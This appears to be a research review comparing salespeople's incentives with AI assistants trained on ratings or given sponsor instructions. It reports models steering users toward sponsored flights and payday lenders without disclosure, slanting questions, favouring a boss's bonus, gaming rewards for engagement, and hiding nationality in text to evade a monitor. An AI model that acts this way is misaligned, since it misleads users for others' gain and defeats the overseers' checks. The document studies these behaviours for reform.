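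Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. They rarely lied about the flights. In another test, the user had already picked an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 usually brought up a sponsored alternative, and in 89% of those cases it did not disclose the sponsorship.

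In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. They also tried adding a short request to the user's message.

| What the user added | Sponsored flights, ten open models | Sponsored flights, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
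| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request removed nearly all the steering. It worked better than an operator instruction to consider only the customer's interest, which lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%. This is strong evidence that the bias came from instructions rather than a settled preference for expensive flights.

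Maier and colleagues credit the neutral table, but the request also included an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction worked almost as well without a table. Travelers who care only about price can state such a rule in a sentence, but people choosing a pension or a doctor usually can't, and they may be asking the assistant because they don't know what to look for.

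The size of the commission had little effect on how often GPT-3.5-turbo made sponsored recommendations. Telling the model that the site would earn 20% instead of 1% changed the rate by no more than 7 percentage points, while raising the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. The advisers at the Spanish investment firm, by contrast, moved clients' money towards the funds that paid them more. The model keeps none of the commission, and it seems to have followed the instruction to favor certain airlines largely regardless of how much they paid.

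In the worst case, the user's request was no help, because the user would have had to suspect a problem first. The researchers told the models to promote three payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe being short of money. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 conversations, and the ten open models in 958 out of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search that would also have included warnings against such a loan, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this was rare. In the original study, GPT-5.1 recommended the lenders 71% of the time.

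### Persuasive messages and slanted questions

Travel sites earn different commissions on different hotels and airlines. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, proposes a way to measure how much these differences bias an assistant's messages. A small model, Qwen-7B, was told what commission the site would earn and wrote messages recommending travel packages. A second model played the traveler and judged each package twice, once after reading the sales message and once after reading a plain list of facts. A fixed formula turned its assessments of fit, trust, risk and urgency into a decision to accept or refuse.

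In 143 such pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points when Qwen-14B played the traveler, a net gain of 11 acceptances. With Llama-3.1-8B the increase was 3.50 points, or five acceptances, which could be due to chance, but a larger follow-up found a similar and statistically significant increase. The effect on an average booking would be smaller, because Liu picked cases in which the traveler was close to undecided. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the commission from that of ordinary salesmanship, since a lively message written without any knowledge of commissions might also beat a list of facts.

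An assistant can also steer people with the questions it asks. Suppose one pair of headphones has better sound, another is more comfortable, and their batteries last equally long. An assistant promoting the comfortable pair can ask, "Which matters more, comfort or battery life?" A buyer who cares most about sound may truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant then recommends the wrong pair.

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested how the question put to a shopper affects the product recommended, using GPT-6 Sol and simulated shoppers in 40 cases. The model that made the final recommendation saw the question and the answer but did not know which product was sponsored. It recommended the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions. The rate was still 40% when Li told the questioner that the platform would benefit from one product but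 instructed it to stay helpful. When Li told it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the rate rose to 70%, and 12 of the 40 shoppers ended up with a worse choice than after a neutral question.

Another AI model checked whether the recommendations matched the shoppers' answers in 20 of the slanted cases and passed all of them, so an auditor who made only that check would have found nothing wrong. The simulated market was very simple, and Li had invented its shoppers' preferences, so the 30-point increase is weak evidence about real shops. The unchanged 40% does show, though, that mentioning a commercial interest does not always bias a model.

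### A manager's bonus

An AI model can be biased toward another person's interests even when there is no sponsor and no one has told it to favor anyone. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) had eight models advise a fictional company on whether to cut spending on a research or marketing project. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. In half of the trials, the company was on course to miss the target by $30,000, and cutting the whole project would save at least $75,000. The model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and was always instructed to be objective.

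When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting a further 8.1% of the project's budget, or about $6,000 out of $75,000. Models that reported to the board recommended cutting a further 3.5%, and those that reported to the auditor a further 4.3%. The bonus made no detectable difference to decisions about equipment, which did not affect that year's operating income.

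The gap between reporting to the chief executive and to the auditor was therefore only 3.8 points, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A follow-up with four models gives better evidence of loyalty. The recommended cuts grew by 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's own boss and by 4.2 points when it belonged to another executive.

Five of the eight models responded to the boss's bonus: Grok 3 Mini, ERNIE 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Seed 2.0 Mini and Qwen 3 80B. OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. The researchers chose the eight partly to include models they expected to respond, so five out of eight is not an estimate of how common this response is among AI models in general.

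The cause is unclear. Training on human ratings may teach a model to please whoever it works for, as in Prendergast's theory of yes men. But a model could also have learned the behavior from text about companies, where people often protect their boss's bonus. Asking the models to identify conflicts of interest reduced the effect of the bonus by about a quarter across four models, though this estimate is very uncertain. Telling them specifically that the bonus was a conflict and must not influence the recommendation reduced the effect by 81%.

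### Does ChatGPT favor buyers?

*ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) argues that ChatGPT advises the buyer and is a poor salesperson for the merchant, which appears to conflict with the other findings. Tannenbaum works for a company in this market, and the paper also promotes specialized sales agents.

The main evidence is a count of phrases in older OpenAI models' first replies to 279 requests for buying advice. Of these replies, 63 contained a phrase such as "recommend" or "best option", 109 contained a qualification such as "it depends", and none contained a phrase such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". GPT-5.4's answers also rarely contained phrases like these last two unless the question mentioned buying or booking.

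The count shows that the models avoided pushing for a quick sale, but it doesn't show whose interests their advice served. An assistant that never writes "add to cart" may still recommend the wrong product. The assistant that recommended a flight at twice the price, for example, could have done so without any of the counted phrases.

The paper's small experiment is consistent with the other audits on the effect of instructions. GPT-5-nano answered each of five invented shoppers twice, once as a general assistant and once with instructions to act as a responsible sales representative. It proposed a next step to two shoppers as an assistant and to all five as a sales representative. In each role, it clearly recommended the right product to three shoppers. Five cases are far too few to show whether a sales role makes advice worse.

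### The newest models and who pays for them

The evidence on the newest models is thin. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and models of about the same age, so their 51% may not apply to later ones. Complaints about ChatGPT 5 suggest that flattery outlasted the withdrawn update, but they do not measure it. Models of the GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro generation still steered users when instructed to. GPT-6 Sol, the newest model in any of these audits, ignored a mild commercial hint but followed an explicit instruction to slant its questions. Its response to the hint may not be an improvement over earlier models, because the tests differed. Li also told the model to remain helpful and examined its questions, while Wu and colleagues asked models to favor certain airlines and examined their recommendations.

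Some companies that offer AI assistants already earn money from advertisements or commissions. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year, according to Maier and colleagues. Google has shown advertisements with AI Overviews, its AI-written answers to searches, on desktop computers since May 2025. Liu writes that Booking, Trip.com and Expedia now offer travel assistants and earn a commission on each booking.

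None of this shows that these companies tell their assistants to favor whoever pays. The researchers wrote the commercial instructions in their audits, and an advertisement can appear beside an answer without changing it. But advertising gives a company another reason to tolerate flattery, because the company earns more when people keep coming back.

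## How far the evidence on salespeople applies to trained models

Brokers on commission and chatbots trained on ratings may misbehave for the same reason, or their misbehavior may only look similar. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that the cause is the same. An employer has to decide in advance what an employee's pay will depend on, and a developer has to make the same decision about a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behavior, but neither can list everything they care about.

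### Rewards as incomplete contracts

A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every situation, but real contracts have gaps. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. People fail to foresee some situations, find others too much work to write down, and leave out others because no court could check whether they had occurred. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

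Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that developers should expect such gaps and look for the reward that works best despite them. They borrow the builder's lesson from Holmstrom and Milgrom, and add the case of an auto repair shop that pays mechanics for completed repairs. The shop can count repairs as easily as a developer can count thumbs-ups, but it has trouble checking a diagnosis, so the mechanics mislead customers about what needs fixing.

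*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls this work mostly a conceptual framework, which is fair because the work explains why rewards have gaps but not how far a model will exploit them. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta have since provided some evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), they trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much the reward depended on "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

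In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The model became bubblier, and when the researchers pushed the training too far, it kept ending its answers with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart as they close a conversation, so the reward model probably gave goodbyes high scores.

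The American loan officers paid for volume also did worse at the part of the job that was harder to measure. There is therefore evidence from both people and trained models that rewarding one easily counted result can worsen others. But Han and colleagues counted hearts and did not check whether users ended up better off, so their test provides little evidence about manipulation itself.

### The vase in the way

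A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A worker paid for each box will walk around the vase, even if her contract doesn't mention vases, because otherwise she might have to pay for it, lose her job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Lawyers say that such a contract has implied terms, which courts and customs supply.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and weigh that condemnation against taking them. Today's language models already have part of this ability, because they learn a great deal about what people condemn from the text they train on. Training on ratings can still override this knowledge. The model that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged harmful behavior in gameable users but went on advising nearly everyone else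 appropriately, so it had kept the norm while learning which users would rate it higher for breaking it.

A worker's sense of shame doesn't disappear when her employer changes the pay plan, but a model's closest equivalent comes from training, and more training can remove it. In RLHF, a penalty for moving away from the original model, weighted by β, offers some protection. But it discourages honest changes as much as dishonest ones, and a developer who wants higher ratings can reduce β.

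There is also a difference in the model's favor. An employee has her own interests, such as paying rent, so her contract has to give her a reason to serve someone else's. An AI system has no rent to pay, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that it shares its designer's goal in principle. The two conflict only where the stated reward differs from that goal.

### Differences that make models worse

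A model gets far more practice than a salesperson. Han and colleagues ran about 10,000 training steps with 128 examples each and compared four possible answers to each example, which makes about five million answers in one or two days. An adviser who sees five clients a day, 250 days a year, holds 50,000 meetings in a 40-year career. A single training run could therefore easily find a sales trick that only one broker in a hundred would discover by accident. The evidence for this comes only from models, since nobody has compared advisers by how many pitches they had tried.

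The model practises mostly on a prediction of what users like, because real users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. It can therefore exploit errors in the prediction as well as weaknesses in people. Salespeople also misjudge customers, but they soon notice when they are badly wrong. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot that Meta trained to keep people engaged. The reward model scored version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's on 70.7% of users' prompts, an unusually high share, but in the live test people engaged 2.9% less with the new version.

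A model has no conscience or reputation except what training supplies. In the Jena experiments, a voluntary bonus seemed to make some advisers more honest by appealing to gratitude. There is no reason to expect gratitude from a training algorithm. Concern for reputation does restrain the company behind a model, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew the flattering ChatGPT update, but only over faults that users notice. It is plausible that appeals to conscience won't work on models, but this is speculative because nobody has tried an equivalent on a model in training.

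### Differences that make models better

Researchers can test a model more thoroughly than a salesperson, for example by asking it the same question a thousand times with one word changed. The Boston study ended after 284 visits, while Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on more than 11,000 situations. Some Hong Kong advisers also seemed to recognize returning mystery shoppers, which a model that keeps no memory of past conversations can't do. Developers can read a model's reward directly, whereas nobody can look up how much a broker cares about commissions compared with clients. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), which applies the multitask theory to AI, calls the structure of the performance measure uniquely transparent in this field.

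Developers can also correct a reward quickly. After version 12, the Meta team began treating a reward-model preference above 65% as a warning sign, and engagement rose again in the next three versions. Wells Fargo, by contrast, took 12 years to act on its own investigators' warning about sales goals.

But a developer uses these advantages to pursue whatever goals it has. The Meta team tested every update on live users, typically with 10% of traffic on each version for a week, and judged success by how many people used the chatbot and how much. *CharacterFlywheel* states that its main focus was engagement, not usefulness. Wells Fargo also measured its branches daily and quickly corrected those that sold too little. There is good evidence from trained models that fast testing can fix a reward, but whether companies will use it to protect users is speculative.

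### Differences that cut both ways

A broker's pay may come entirely from commission, but a model trained on users' ratings is usually trained on other signals too, and these can restrain flattery. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting users' hearts sometimes penalized proper refusals, because users rarely like a refusal, and they relied on the safety reward to correct this. The result therefore depends on the balance between the signals, and OpenAI believes it upset that balance by accident. The evidence on people also supports the idea that other incentives can offset a bad one, since advisers in Jena became more honest when clients could choose and recognize them.

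A model can manipulate people without intending to. If it has only drifted towards pleasing answers, it isn't trying to hide them. That is reassuring, but it also means that looking for signs that the model knows it is misleading people won't reveal the problem. The Canadian advisers were sincere, so they raise the same difficulty, and evidence from both people and models supports this inference too.

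A model can encounter an incentive in its instructions or in its training. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers tell a model about payments or conflicting goals in its instructions, and concludes that models respond to contracts, to what others can observe and to social framing. In one experiment, a shopping task by Phelps and Ranson, a model's earlier training could override what the user wanted. These experiments resemble giving an employee a new pay plan. Training on ratings is more like changing who the employee is, so the experiments' results do not automatically apply to it.

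### Asking for the rating after the outcome

For a trained model, the closest equivalent to changing an adviser's pay is changing when the rater gives the rating and what the rater has seen by then. Liang and colleagues made this change for their second chatbot, and its real customers regretted fewer purchases.

1. A simulated customer who needs, say, a television with 8K resolution talks to the chatbots of two stores. Each chatbot can see a table of prices and features that the customer cannot.
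2. The customer buys one of three products or leaves.
3. Another model simulates the result. A buyer learns whether the product has the required feature.
4. Only then does the customer say which store gave better service, and the researchers train the chatbot on that choice.

Liang and colleagues call this hindsight simulation. The simulation in step 3 must not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, because otherwise the chatbot could earn a good rating by making the simulated future look too good. As long as the simulation meets this condition, the chatbot has no reason to mislead, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

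They collected 11,000 such comparisons each for shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. On their scale from −1 to 1, a small Llama model trained on immediate ratings left simulated shoppers with an average benefit of −0.71, although the shoppers were almost perfectly satisfied. When the model was trained on hindsight ratings instead, the average benefit was 0.18. It was still 0.12 when the same small model also simulated the outcomes, which it did less accurately than the large one. In the experiment with real shoppers, satisfaction with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell by more than a point, to 2.65 out of 5, once people learned what they had bought, while satisfaction with the one trained on hindsight ratings hardly changed.

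Training with hindsight failed for a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot mentioned only the first, so the customer paid $180 more than necessary. This customer would still have been content in hindsight, because the racks do adjust. The buyers of JPMorgan's 9% bond were probably in the same position. Liang and colleagues also tested a fuller form of hindsight that reveals everything about all the options, but using it in real life would require someone who knows all the options.

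Hindsight feedback is also limited by how much time it covers. In the mathematical analysis, each period counts for a fixed fraction γ of the one before, and the feedback approaches the ideal as the hindsight gets longer. After n periods, the share of the total weight still unseen is γⁿ. If each year counts 5% less than the last, ten years of hindsight leave 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, unseen. That gap matters a great deal for a pension, though hardly at all for a television.

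Evidence from both people and models favors later ratings for advice with quick results. The evidence on people is thinner and comes mainly from the clients in Jena who paid bonuses after learning how good the advice had been. For advice with slow results, the case for later ratings is speculative. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want companies to train on real delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress towards a person's goals. They acknowledge that such signals are rare and noisy, and that it is hard to tell which of many conversations caused them. They propose offering a model trained this way as a mode that users can choose. The people who most want validation seem unlikely to choose it, much as the German bank's flat fee attracted clients who already had better portfolios.

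### Asking for approval before the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, recommend almost the reverse. They worry that systems will learn long plans nobody understands, so they want training not to reward a step for what it leads to later. The idea resembles Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, which would take the action they expect an overseer to rate most highly after careful thought, instead of the action that best achieves a goal. In both proposals, the approval comes from an overseer, not from the user who receives the advice.

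Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, an overseer scores each step by how useful it looks for the future, without seeing what happens next, and training uses only that score and any immediate reward. The Boston advisers praised a client's portfolio before telling the client to leave it. Suppose a chatbot uses the same tactic, and an overseer scores its insincere praise at −1, but the praise adds 2 to the expected reward from a later sale. Ordinary training counts both, for a total of 1, and makes the praise more common, whereas MONA counts only the −1 and makes it less common.

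Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a model that rewrote each loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision based on the rewritten text. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrites. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's debts as very low for her income, but said an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality, and did about as well as was possible without it.

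The hidden code came back when the researchers based approval on results instead, having a fixed copy of a model make the loan decision and rewarding the summary based on the result. They present this as a warning about hindsight feedback like Liang's. The warning applies where a model can get a good result by forbidden means. In the shopping task, the result was close to what the customer wanted, so rewarding it did little harm.

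Farquhar and colleagues say that advance approval can't cure sycophancy, because a flattering answer can win approval in a single step. They add that a model still gains by misleading the overseer. Advance approval also prevents a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers do not recommend it for today's systems.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small follow-up, shows how much depends on the overseer. It used a grid game in which a program can cheat by blocking a camera. Under ordinary training, the program cheated 91.5% of the time. With a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. With an overseer that had learned from examples, it also never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low completion rate to very short training runs, so the result leaves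 open whether a realistic overseer would be good enough.

The human counterpart would be a salaried adviser whose supervisor approves every recommendation before the client hears it. None of the reforms described earlier tested this, so the only evidence comes from models. The American bank's loan reviews give some reason for doubt, because reviewers who see only the file miss whatever it leaves out.

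| Manipulation | Rating after a simulated outcome | Overseer's approval in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim that the customer would soon discover | Discourages it | Discourages it if the overseer spots it |
| Silence about a better option | Leaves it, unless the simulation reveals the other options | Discourages it if the overseer knows the other options |
| Flattery in a single answer | Discourages it if it leads to a bad result within the simulation | Leaves it if the overseer likes the answer |
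| Early praise that makes a later sale easier | Can reward it if the customer ends up content | Removes the reward from the later sale |
| Breaking a rule in one step to get a better result in the next | Can reward it | Removes the reward from the later result |

Experiments support the first and last rows, and the dishwasher example supports the second row for hindsight. The rest is inferred from how the methods work. Simply combining the two methods would not give the benefits of both, because an overseer who sees simulated outcomes starts to reward whatever produces them.

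### What there is to disclose

A client who learns the commissions on two bonds knows which recommendation to doubt. A notice that a chatbot was trained on thumbs-ups would be less specific. It would warn users that any answer might be too agreeable, but they couldn't tell from it how far to adjust for that in a given answer or in which direction. A more useful notice would give a measured rate, such as how often the model agrees with people who are wrong. It is unclear whether users would correct for that rate properly, and the experiments on human advisers are not encouraging.

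When somebody pays to have a product recommended, disclosure for AI models works more as it does in finance, because a label can identify the product. But there is evidence from both human advisers and AI models that disclosure isn't enough, since people often follow advice they know is biased.

Telling specialists about the reward looks more promising. Without asking any users, Shapira and colleagues were able to measure how often public reward models favored agreement. An outside auditor could do the same with a company's private reward models. Evidence from models supports the view that this would work technically, but it is speculative whether it would change what companies do.

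### Monitors that become targets

*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) applies three remedies from the economics of hiring to AI models. A company can test a model before using it, obtain information from the model itself, or check its output in use. The second remedy applies least well to models. Employers can learn from a degree because earning one takes a weak candidate more effort than a strong one, but a model can claim to be honest without any effort. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest watching how willingly a system asks for human guidance, since asking should disadvantage a badly aligned system more. They add that such a system could ask only about decisions where it had nothing to lose.

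Checking output is more useful, and there is good evidence that it works on people, since complaints rose when American investment advisers moved to weaker supervisors. With a model, the effect depends on what the developer does with the findings. A developer who trains against a monitor also rewards whatever the monitor misses, as happened with the filters that backfired. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic. Carroll, in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, compares it to whack-a-mole, because the incentive to manipulate remains after each fix.

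Wells Fargo's employees also learned to defeat a check that affected their pay, by changing customers' phone numbers. The evidence from both salespeople and models therefore supports keeping at least one check separate from the reward. A bank can keep a check secret from its staff, but secrecy isn't enough for a model, which can end up evading a check it doesn't know about if the check affects its training. The check has to stay out of training altogether. It also can't be used repeatedly to choose which version to release, because that is a slower form of training.

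### Counterparts to the other reforms

| Reform for advisers | Closest counterpart for a model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the same for every product | Already true of a thumbs-up; a sponsored assistant could receive equal payments | People only. The size of the commission hardly affected the older model that researchers tested |
| Ban commissions | Leave users' ratings out of training | Both sides, but paid raters also favor agreement somewhat |
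| Weaken sales incentives | Give ratings less weight, or pull the model back more strongly towards its original behavior | Both sides |
| Let one employee sell and another advise | Use separate models for selling and advising | Speculative. Slanted questions from one model misled a second that did not know the sponsor |
| Impose a fiduciary duty | Put the duty on the company that runs the assistant | People only. An instruction to consider only the customer's interest reduced steering but did not end it |
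| Publish advisers' records | Publish test results for each version of a model | Speculative for models; weak for people, since few clients use the records |
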